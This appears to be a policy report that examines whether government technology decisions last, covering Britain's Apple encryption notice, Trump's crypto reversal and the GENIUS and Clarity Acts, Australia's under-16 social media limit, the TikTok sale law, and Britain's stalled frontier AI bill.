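The tribunal confirmed on 19 November 2026 that the government had given Apple a notice. It concluded that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about the order while the Home Office publicly refused to confirm it, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Home Office said its leak investigations had found no source, but gave the judges no details. This undermines the government's claim that secrecy was essential, since officials seem to have told reporters about the order while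 keeping it secret from Parliament.

Keeping some details secret is still defensible, because criminals could learn from a published notice which services the police can read. The tribunal agreed that publishing all the evidence would damage national security, and rejected only the argument that confirming the notice's existence would do so.

### The tests so far

| Policy | Survived the leader's term? | Survived a change of leader or party? | Applied in practice? |
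|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper and later escrow plans (Clinton) | No, abandoned by 1999 | Not tested | Barely, in one company's product |
| Looser export rules of 1999 and 2000 (Clinton) | Yes | Yes, under four later presidents | Yes |
| Decision not to seek an access law (Obama) | Yes, though the Justice Department went to court | In part: a bill appeared in 2020 but failed | Yes |
| Worldwide order to Apple, January 2025 (Starmer) | No, reportedly withdrawn within ten months | Not tested | In part, as Apple withdrew the feature only in Britain |
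| Order for British users, September 2025 (Starmer) | Yes | Yes so far, under Burnham | In part, with a legal challenge pending |

Andy Burnham's government has defended the notice. After the November ruling, a spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police, and that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions. New users in Britain still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection. Those who already have it will eventually have to switch it off, but Apple had not set a deadline by 19 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

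Apple brought a new case in July 2026, and the tribunal is likely to hear it in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that ministers cannot use these notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If it wins on that point, the Home Office would probably have to ask Parliament for a wider power, and MPs could then publicly debate a matter that ministers have so far refused to discuss.

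## Cryptocurrency: Trump's move from critic to sponsor

In July 2019 Donald Trump tweeted that he was "not a fan" of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, whose value he said was "based on thin air". Six years later he signed the first major American law written for the industry, and his family was selling its own crypto products. Trump sided with an organised interest, whereas most leaders in the earlier cases opposed one, so the lobbying against his new position came from the industry's competitors and critics.

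### From "thin air" to Nashville

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can hold and transfer without a bank, because a network of computers keeps the record of who owns what. In 2019 Trump objected that the tokens were volatile and helped drug dealers. In June 2021, after leaving office, he told Fox Business that bitcoin "just seems like a scam" and complained that it competed with the dollar.

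Trump began making money from crypto in December 2022, when he licensed his image for a series of digital trading cards. His public position changed in 2024. In May his campaign started taking donations in crypto, and in July he told a bitcoin conference in Nashville that he would make the United States the "crypto capital of the planet". He also promised to keep the government's stock of seized bitcoin and to fire Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on his first day as president.

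Gensler was the industry's main opponent in Joe Biden's administration. He argued that most tokens are securities, like company shares, so their sellers must register with the SEC and disclose information to buyers. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase and Binance, two of the largest token exchanges. The companies replied that rules designed for shares did not fit tokens, and that the SEC was making policy through lawsuits instead of writing new rules. Gensler's supporters could point to FTX, an exchange that had collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers about $8 billion.

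### An order, dropped lawsuits and a law

Gensler resigned on the day of Trump's inauguration. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that revoked Biden's 2022 order on crypto, set up a working group to propose new rules and barred federal agencies from creating a digital dollar. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February and its case against Binance in May. In April the Justice Department disbanded its crypto enforcement team. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) notes that the new SEC chair, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry.

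These changes came quickly because Biden's policy had consisted mostly of lawsuits and guidance, with no statute to repeal and few rules that required a new round of public comment.

Congress then passed the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It covers stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to buy them back at a fixed price, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold at least a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of stablecoins, and must publish the make-up of these reserves monthly. If an issuer fails, holders have first claim on the reserves. The Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, and the House by 308 to 122.

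The industry wanted a second law even more, a market-structure bill that would settle which agency oversees which tokens and what exchanges and brokers must do. The bill before Congress, the Clarity Act, would divide oversight between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), with most of the control going to the CFTC, a far smaller regulator. Under the version the House passed in July 2025, a token could move from the SEC to the CFTC once its network was certified as "mature", according to a summary in Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. Critics told NPR that the industry had picked the weaker regulator to avoid scrutiny. Industry executives denied this.

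Companies wanted a statute because they had just seen how quickly an administration could change policies that were not written into law. Ryan VanGrack, Coinbase's vice chair, also argued for the bill on consumer grounds, telling NPR that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight.

### The president's own stake

Trump and his sons co-founded World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that launched in autumn 2024. It sells its own token and issues a stablecoin called USD1, the kind of product the GENIUS Act covers. Three days before his January 2025 inauguration, Trump also launched a memecoin, a token used only for speculation or to show support for the person or joke it is named after.

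Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 showed more than $1 billion in crypto income. Reuters' *Trump made more than $1.4 billion in crypto last year* (2026) attributed almost $800 million of its total to World Liberty. The Associated Press' *Trump filing shows he took in about $1.2 billion from crypto businesses* (2026) gave a lower total for the same filing. Compton's *Trump financial disclosure reveals more than $1B in crypto income* (2026) reported $635 million in royalties from the memecoin. Buyers did much worse, as the coin fell from a peak of around $74 to less than $1 by November 2026, according to House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Blasts Trump’s Latest Attempt to Cash In* (2026).

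Trump is accused of setting policy for an industry that now pays him. Most of his income comes from digital assets that have benefited from his policies, according to Reuters' *Trump reports more than US$1.4 billion in income from crypto ventures* (2026). The White House says he has no conflicts of interest and plays no role in the family business (Oladeji, *Trump made over $1 billion last year, mostly from crypto*, 2026). But playing no role in the business does not prevent him from profiting from it. The main federal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to presidents, so his position may be legal even if it gives him a strong reason to favour the industry.

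The dates suggest that personal profit better explains why Trump kept his new position than why he adopted it. He made his promises in Nashville before World Liberty and the memecoin launched. The trading cards had earned him some money by then, but in 2024 he also wanted the industry's donations and crypto owners' votes. Once he was in office, returning to his 2019 views would have cost his family a large part of its income. No leader in the earlier cases had a comparable reason to keep a new position.

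### Fairshake's money

Fairshake is a group of three super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its main funders are Coinbase, the crypto company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of the committees, Defend American Jobs, backs Republicans, and another, Protect Progress, backs Democrats. AI companies and investors have since copied the model.

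*The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that the industry spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, nearly all of it through Fairshake. About $40 million went toward defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a leading critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake took credit for Brown's loss, but he lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by 11, so he may well have lost without Fairshake's spending.

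The Fairshake network spent $154.5 million in 2026, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Committee filings compiled in PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* show $105.0 million in spending by Defend American Jobs, $30.3 million by Protect Progress and $19.4 million by Fairshake itself. With smaller crypto committees included, the industry's total was about $170 million.

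A Fairshake spokesman said the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White, a critic of the industry who tracks its spending, counts slightly differently and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the money went to losing candidates. Brown returned to the Senate in a special election despite $64 million of crypto spending against him. In Wisconsin the industry lost Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

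Crypto spending was more successful in party primaries, where fewer people vote and most candidates are less well known. Crypto committees spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, including $30.8 million to back candidates who won. These figures don't show how a race would have gone without the spending. The Democrats' strong year hurt Republicans whether or not crypto companies supported them, just as Trump's lead in Ohio had hurt Brown in 2024.

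Fairshake could influence politicians even without changing election results. A senator who saw $40 million spent against Brown had a reason to avoid a fight with the industry, even if the money had not decided the race. White argues that this fear gave the committees much of their leverage, and that the 2026 results have reduced it. Crypto groups entered the midterms with about $260 million and spent roughly two-thirds of it, so they still have money to spend.

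### Banks, campaigners and Democrats push back

The banks complained mainly about interest. A company with $100 billion of stablecoins in circulation and reserves earning 4% would receive $4 billion a year, and could attract customers by sharing that income. Banks warned that people would move their savings out of ordinary accounts, leaving less money for loans, particularly at small local banks. Crypto companies replied that banks were protecting their own profits, because many accounts pay savers almost nothing.

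The GENIUS Act gave the banks much of what they wanted by forbidding stablecoin issuers to pay interest. It did not clearly stop an exchange from paying "rewards" on stablecoins that customers keep there, so the banks tried to close that gap in the Clarity Act. This put them in conflict with Coinbase, which pays such rewards. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support for a Senate draft of the bill, partly because it limited rewards, and the Banking Committee postponed its vote. The bill then missed a 4 July target for Trump's signature. According to *CLARITY Act Stalls* (Mathew, 2026), disagreements about stablecoin interest, ethics rules and decentralised finance (trading through software without a company in the middle) had kept it short of the votes it needed.

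Senator Elizabeth Warren and other progressive Democrats campaigned against the bill, with support from groups such as Demand Progress. They said it would let Trump add to his crypto profits. The bill's sponsors had included some ethics provisions, but Democrats considered them too weak, according to Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns*.

On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Every Democrat who voted and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. Hours before she voted no, Kirsten Gillibrand, one of the industry's strongest Democratic supporters, had privately urged colleagues to let the bill advance, according to Sledge (2026), in *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill*.

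Three of the Republicans cited the effect on lending by community banks, and the fourth, Thom Tillis, switched his vote for procedural reasons, according to Davis-Diver. The banks' objections therefore lost the bill three votes but did not decide the outcome, because it would have had only 53 votes even if all four Republicans had voted in favour. It also needed the votes of at least seven Democrats, and no Democrat voted for it.

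Sledge attributes the Democrats' refusal to the scale of Trump's profits, which made centrists reluctant to side with the industry in public. This probably explains much of the refusal, but it cannot explain all of it, because World Liberty and the memecoin already existed when 18 Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act. By September 2026, the disclosure had shown how much Trump earned, and an election was seven weeks away. The Clarity Act also raised bigger questions about investor protection than the GENIUS Act had. If Sledge is even partly right, the financial stake that tied Trump to his new position also helped block a second law that would have protected it.

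### The next Congress

The Clarity Act will expire on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress replaces the old one (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of its main sponsors, was still defending it in mid-November, saying it closed a loophole on tokens that Democrats had raised (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). In a report, the crypto exchange Bybit and the data firm DefiLlama called passage before January possible but unlikely (cited in Bulusu, 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*).

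Democrats will control both houses from January, but they are divided on crypto legislation. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, said in November that the first crypto bill the committee passes must stop what she calls Trump's crypto corruption. She also promised to investigate his memecoin and other ventures. Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, two House Democrats who are more sympathetic to crypto, have raised the possibility of a revised Clarity Act in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027*.

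In the short term, investigations are more likely than a law limiting Trump's crypto business, because they need no Republican votes and he cannot veto them. Democrats were already planning subpoenas in July, according to *Democrats prepare Trump financial investigations after $2.2 billion disclosure* (Deese, 2026). Trump could veto limits on his business or accept them in exchange for a market-structure law, but accepting them would mean giving up income.

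### What a successor could undo

A change in an industry's favour is likely to last longer than one against it. Loosening can take effect at once, since a regulator can drop a lawsuit in a day, while Biden's menthol rule was still unfinished after nearly four years. Companies then build products around the looser policy and have more to lose if it ends. The people it may harm are mostly future investors, who do not organise because they do not yet know they will lose money. Bill Clinton's looser export rules for encryption, which have lasted since 2000, fit this pattern.

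Much of Trump's crypto policy would be legally easy to reverse, however. A later president could revoke his executive orders as easily as he revoked Biden's. A new SEC chair could withdraw the agency's friendlier guidance and start suing companies again. But the SEC cannot bring the same claims against Coinbase and Binance, because it agreed to dismiss those cases "with prejudice". It generally has five years to seek penalties, so officials who took over in early 2029 could still pursue conduct from 2024 onwards. Companies would respond that they had relied on what the SEC told them under Trump.

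The two parts that are harder to remove are the GENIUS Act and a resolution that Trump signed in April 2025 under the Congressional Review Act. The resolution cancelled a Biden-era rule that would have made some decentralised trading platforms report their customers' sales to the tax authorities. The Review Act protects that cancellation by banning similar rules.

| Policy | Survived the leader's term? | Survived a change of leader or party? | Applied in practice? |
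|---|---|---|---|
| The SEC's lawsuits against exchanges (Biden) | Yes | No, Trump's officials dropped the main ones within months | Yes, until 2025 |
| Executive orders and lighter enforcement (Trump) | Yes so far | Not yet tested | Yes |
| GENIUS Act (Trump) | Yes so far | Not yet tested | In part, since it takes full effect in stages |
| Market-structure law (Trump) | Not enacted, and the bill expires in January 2027 | Not tested | No |

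The GENIUS Act's main rules take effect by 18 January 2027, and from July 2028 exchanges may generally offer Americans only stablecoins from approved issuers. By the time Trump leaves office in January 2029, issuers will have paid for licences and banks may be selling stablecoins themselves. Issuers, banks and some of the Democrats who voted for the law would then have a reason to defend it. A successor who disliked it could still tighten the detailed rules without new legislation. A major failure would make that easier to justify. Waters was already calling for stronger accountability in October 2026, after a $6.3 billion hack of Binance.

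## Social media: Australia's age limit and America's TikTok law

In 2024 Australia and the United States each passed a social media law with support from both main parties. The Australian law bars children under 16 from holding accounts on the big platforms, and a regulator has enforced it since December 2025. The American law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose its American users. It took effect on 19 January 2025, and the next day Donald Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it.

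### Albanese changes his mind about age checks

In August 2023 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's Labor government decided not to make websites verify users' ages. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, had sent ministers a plan for age checks, aimed mainly at pornography, and recommended a trial. Ministers replied that the technology was immature and that every method had problems with privacy, security or accuracy.

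In May 2024 the government agreed to pay for a trial after all. In September Albanese promised a law on a minimum age for social media by the end of the year, and in November he set the age at 16.

Campaigners had pressed for this throughout 2024. The group 36 Months, co-founded by the radio presenter Michael Wipfli, collected more than 100,000 signatures for raising the usual minimum age from 13 to 16. Parents whose children had died after online bullying or abuse also spoke publicly. News Corp, the country's largest newspaper publisher, ran the campaign "Let Them Be Kids". The company also had a commercial grievance, because Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had said in March that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news.

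Party competition probably mattered at least as much. In June the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised a ban for under-16s within 100 days of taking office, and an election was due by May 2025. A YouGov poll that November found 77% support for the ban. By adopting the policy, Albanese denied Dutton an election issue and gained the cross-party support that New Zealand's smoke-free law had lacked.

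### A law in nine days

The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024, and Parliament passed it on 29 November. A Senate committee accepted public submissions for a single day and received about 15,000.

Australia's law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. It doesn't punish children or parents, and it doesn't stop a child from watching videos without logging in. Platforms cannot require government identity documents as the only proof of age.

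Meta and Google asked Parliament to wait for the results of the age-check trial. Meta also wanted app stores to check ages, which would have moved much of the work to Apple and Google. Meta was still making this argument in August 2026, when it called for "a single reliable age signal" from app stores or operating systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

Many critics of the age limit had no commercial interest in it. In October 2024 the Australian Child Rights Taskforce published an open letter in which more than 140 academics and organisations called a ban too blunt. They worried that it would cut some children off from support and give platforms less reason to make their services safe for children who used them despite the ban. The Australian Human Rights Commission also had serious reservations, partly because adults would have to prove their age too.

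### YouTube loses its exemption

The communications minister, Michelle Rowland, said in November 2024 that YouTube would be exempt because of its educational value. Its competitors objected. TikTok compared the plan to banning all soft drinks for children except Coca-Cola.

In June 2025 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, advised the government to drop the exemption. She cited a survey in which children named YouTube more often than any other platform as a place where they had seen harmful content. Rowland's successor, Anika Wells, withdrew the exemption on 30 July, although Google had threatened to sue.

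The promise to YouTube lasted about eight months. It concerned rules that the minister had yet to make, so Wells could abandon it without Parliament's approval. Google lobbied alone, against both the regulator and other platforms.

### The first year of the age limit

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 310,000 others by early March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Fewer children than that were affected, because many had several accounts and some accounts were inactive.

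Surveys give a better idea of what changed. In January and February 2026 the regulator, eSafety, questioned 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), it surveyed families with children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and followed up with about 1,000 parents and children in March and April.

| Measure | Before the law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account, according to parents | 49.7% | 31.3% |
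| Children with an account, in the family survey | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The parents' survey probably overstates the fall in accounts. In the family survey, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Overall use fell only slightly, partly because the law still lets children watch without an account.

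An independent study led by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and also found little change. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months after the law took effect, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Depending on the platform, 9% to 29% of the adolescents reported using someone else's account, and about 15% to 19% reported using a fake one.

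The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age (50.2%), while 37.1% said they had listed their age as 16 or over. The regulator has an interest in blaming the platforms for a weak result, but it also found that some platforms had let children repeat the same age test until they passed.

Children's responses show early signs of the social change that supporters wanted. The share who said most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer felt those without it were missing out. But 65.4% said the law had not affected them, and most reported little or no change in their wellbeing. eSafety says it is too early to judge whether the policy has achieved its aims. Parents' support stayed at about 68%, so evasion had not yet made the law unpopular with them.

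### Enforcement, courts and American pressure

In March 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To win a penalty, it must prove in court that a platform did not take reasonable steps, and showing that a child has an account is not enough. The government responded with a bill to widen the regulator's power to demand information and raise the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia*.

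Some critics thought the bill went too far, and others doubted it would achieve much. The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, said in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* that the bill would allow "regulatory fishing expeditions". Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, said there was a limit to what higher penalties and better information could achieve. They noted that a 2024 review had recommended letting courts base penalties on a company's global turnover, at a rate of perhaps 5%. For Meta, which had revenue of about US$165 billion in 2024, a 5% penalty would be about US$8 billion, more than 100 times the new maximum.

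By October the commissioner had new powers and was using them to prepare Federal Court cases over the five services, Wells told Bloomberg, but had not yet filed any. Meta's reported total of removed accounts rose from over 750,000 in August to 1,536,000 by 6 December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The threat of court action may have caused some of the increase, but Meta also said it was doing more to stop children from registering again, so the total may include some children more than once.

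The High Court also heard two challenges to the law on 3 and 4 November, one from Reddit and one from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. Both argue that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate", as AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026) reported. The government's lawyer called it a modest and justified limit. Reddit also says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

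American politicians have applied pressure too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. In November Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Inman Grant to testify about what he saw as a threat to Americans' free speech.

Australia kept its age limit, whereas Britain reportedly withdrew its worldwide order to Apple after American objections. Jordan complained mainly about orders to remove posts worldwide, which the age limit does not involve. Albanese would also have had to abandon a popular law in public, while British ministers could withdraw an order they had never confirmed.

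### Trump turns from banning TikTok to saving it

In August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on TikTok, saying China could use the app to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. He relied on a law about economic emergencies that does not let presidents block personal communications or the exchange of information. Federal judges stopped the ban before it took effect, and Joe Biden revoked the order in June 2021.

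Congress tried again in 2024 with a bill to force a sale of TikTok. On 7 March the company showed its American users a message urging them to call their representatives. The calls overwhelmed congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill by 50 votes to 0 the same day. Trump then posted that getting rid of TikTok would double the business of Facebook, which had suspended him in 2021. Four days later he told CNBC that he still considered TikTok a security risk, but that many young people would "go crazy without it".

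News reports suggested another motive. Jeff Yass, one of the largest Republican donors, co-founded the investment firm Susquehanna, which owned about 15% of ByteDance. Trump met Yass shortly before changing his position but said they had not discussed TikTok. The evidence that Yass influenced him is the timing and the size of the stake.

The three explanations are compatible, and nothing published so far shows which mattered most. Trump's grudge against Facebook predated the 2024 campaign, so it cannot explain the timing of his reversal by itself. The election gave him a new reason to care about TikTok's users, and he opened an account in June 2024. He later credited the app with helping him win young voters, which gave him a reason to keep his new position. He also changed sides on cryptocurrency during the same campaign.

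### What the TikTok law required

The House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65 despite Trump's objection, and Biden signed a revised version on 24 April 2024 as part of a foreign aid package. ByteDance had 270 days to complete a "qualified divestiture". If it failed to do so, app stores could not offer TikTok, and hosting companies could not help to distribute or update it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, which could in theory reach $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

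A sale had to meet two conditions. First, a foreign adversary could no longer control TikTok's American business, and the law treated a company as controlled if owners from such a country held 20% or more of it. Second, the business could have no operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos or an agreement to share data. The president would decide whether a sale qualified.

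The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, rejecting TikTok's argument that it violated free speech. The court accepted that the government had a legitimate interest in keeping Americans' data from China. Biden's officials left enforcement to the next administration. TikTok shut down in the United States on the night of 18 January and returned the next day, after Trump promised an order to protect the companies that carried it.

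### Five orders not to enforce the law

Trump signed five orders in 2025 that together suspended enforcement of the TikTok law for a year. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president certified to Congress that there was a route to a sale, significant progress towards it and binding legal agreements. Trump did not claim in the first order that any of these existed, and the later orders kept enforcement suspended long after a 90-day extension would have ended.

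Presidents normally have some freedom over enforcement, because no government can pursue every violation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to act. But Trump suspended an entire law and promised in advance that companies would not be liable. His attorney general, Pam Bondi, wrote to Apple, Google and others that the law had to give way to the president's national security duties, and that the Justice Department was giving up its claims against them. Apple and Google returned TikTok to their app stores in February 2025.

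Hardly anyone could challenge the suspension in court. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and a private plaintiff would have needed to show a concrete injury. The companies that carried TikTok benefited from the suspension. Meta might have claimed it was losing advertising to an illegal competitor, but it did not sue. Members of Congress can rarely sue a president for failing to carry out a law.

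Trump set the TikTok law aside by not enforcing it, so he didn't need the votes to repeal it. Unlike Britain's cap on care costs, the law was already in force when the government set it aside.

### Did the sale meet the law's terms?

In December 2025, TikTok signed a deal for a new American joint venture with investors including the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture*, 2025). The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, MGX and the private equity firm Silver Lake each hold 15%. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own about 30%, and one of the backers is an affiliate of Yass's firm. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the limit.

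The deal therefore appears to meet the ownership condition, but whether it meets the condition on operations is doubtful. The law ruled out "any cooperation" on running the recommendation algorithm. The joint venture licenses ByteDance's algorithm and retrains it on American data, which Oracle stores. This continuing licence looks like cooperation, although supporters can reply that the venture controls the retrained version and that Oracle checks it. ByteDance also kept control of advertising and online shopping on the American app.

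Trump declared the deal a qualified divestiture in September 2025, before the parties signed it. The law left that judgement to the president, and no court has reviewed his decision. The sale also closed a year after the deadline, and about nine months after the latest date an extension could have allowed.

In July 2026 Justice Department lawyers concluded that federal employees could use TikTok again, although a separate 2022 law banning the app from government devices was still in force. A senator called the decision "deeply concerning" (Combs, 2026, *Senator says US DOJ's TikTok decision is 'deeply concerning'*). Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), a commentary by a critic of both the ban and the deal, argues that the plain words of the 2022 law still cover the app because ByteDance owns part of the company.

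The 2024 law still had an effect, because ByteDance had resisted selling for years and would hardly have given up most of its American venture without the threat of a ban. Bondi's letters could not fully remove that threat, since a later attorney general might not honour them and could seek penalties within the usual five-year limit. A formal sale gave Apple, Google and Oracle better protection than another extension would have.

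### Why the two statutes had different results

Albanese proposed Australia's age limit himself and, having won the May 2025 election, was still prime minister when it took effect. America's TikTok law had been in force for one day when Biden, who signed it, was succeeded by Trump, who had campaigned on saving TikTok. Australia has not yet had a prime minister who opposes the age limit, so its better record does not show that it is more durable.

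Who enforced each law also mattered. Australia gave enforcement to a separate regulator, which can investigate and go to court without the prime minister's approval. The regulator also publishes surveys and compliance reports, so any neglect would be easy to see. The American law depended on an attorney general whom the president can dismiss. But only the regulator can seek penalties under Australia's age limit, so a later government could weaken enforcement by appointing a less active commissioner, cutting the budget or using ministerial rules to exempt platforms.

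The kind of action each law required also mattered. Platforms in Australia have to keep checking ages, and they can do this badly for months before anyone proves it. The TikTok law required one sale by one date, so any failure was obvious, but the only official who could punish it had orders not to.

| Policy | Survived the leader's term? | Survived a change of leader or party? | Applied in practice? |
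|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's minimum age (Albanese) | Yes so far | Not yet tested, though the main opposition party backed it | In part, as many children keep accounts |
| Exemption for YouTube (Albanese) | No, withdrawn after eight months | Not tested | No |
| TikTok ban of 2020 (Trump) | Yes, but only on paper | No, Biden revoked it | No, courts blocked it |
| TikTok sale law (Biden) | Yes | Only on paper at first, as Trump suspended it | Late and in part, through the 2026 sale |
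| Support for keeping TikTok (Trump) | Yes so far | Not yet tested | Yes |

The Australian government must begin a review of the age limit by December 2027, and the High Court could strike the law down before then. In the United States, a president who takes office in January 2029 could decide that the TikTok sale never met the law's requirements. By then the joint venture would have operated for three years, and its American owners would fight to keep it.

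## Britain's promised law on the most powerful AI models

In 2023 the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak set up a state body to test advanced AI, but refused to rush into legislation. Labour then promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and won power in July 2024. The promised bill has never reached Parliament, though the testing body has now worked under three prime ministers.

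### Sunak's alarm without a law

By 2022 the government's policy was to have existing regulators lightly supervise the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy. Sunak became more worried in 2023, when he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he recalled in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

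In a speech that October, Sunak warned that AI could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme case, humanity could lose control of it. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He wanted the state to study the models first.

A week later Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Matt Clifford, who helped organise it for him, told a House of Commons committee that the summit could not wait because he expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

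Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit to test new models for dangerous abilities. Companies cooperated voluntarily. Before the summit, the government had asked them about their safety practices. Anthropic's reply, *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), covers nine areas, including outside testing and model security.

Sunak had therefore changed his position on how dangerous AI was and on what the state should know about it, but not on legislation. In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually need AI laws, once the risks were better understood, but it set no date.

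### How Labour's promise faded

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's planned laws, was vaguer, saying that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and naming no AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute independence from ministers.

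The government first had to consult on its proposals, and it kept postponing the consultation. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a Labour peer was still asking when it would begin (Hansard, 2026).

American policy changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, connect the refusal with the government's main aim of economic growth. Three days after the summit, ministers renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias and free speech. In the same announcement, they included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Later that month, the Guardian quoted Labour sources who said ministers had delayed the bill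 to stay in line with Trump's administration.

Copyright caused a further delay. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies train models on books, music and journalism unless the owners objected. Artists and publishers were furious, and the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for them to another bill. By June 2025 Kyle was planning a single "comprehensive" bill on both safety and copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year and made a short law for a handful of companies depend on settling the copyright dispute. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, retreated from the copyright proposal in March 2026. That July she told MPs that she was still working on how smaller artists could be paid, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

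Britain also had more reason to avoid annoying Washington. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a technology deal that committed them to "pro-innovation" AI policies, and American companies promised £31 billion of investment. The deal was not legally binding. The United States reportedly suspended it three months later over unrelated trade disputes, so ministers gained little if they had held back the bill partly to protect such a deal.

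The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no frontier AI bill, but it did include a bill to let companies test new products under relaxed rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the promised binding rules "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". In June, six weeks before he left office, Keir Starmer told a technology conference that Britain was on the brink of "something truly extraordinary" with AI, but also urged technology companies to do more to keep people safe (Moore, 2026, *Keir Starmer says the UK is “on the precipice of something truly extraordinary”*).

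### Burnham's warnings

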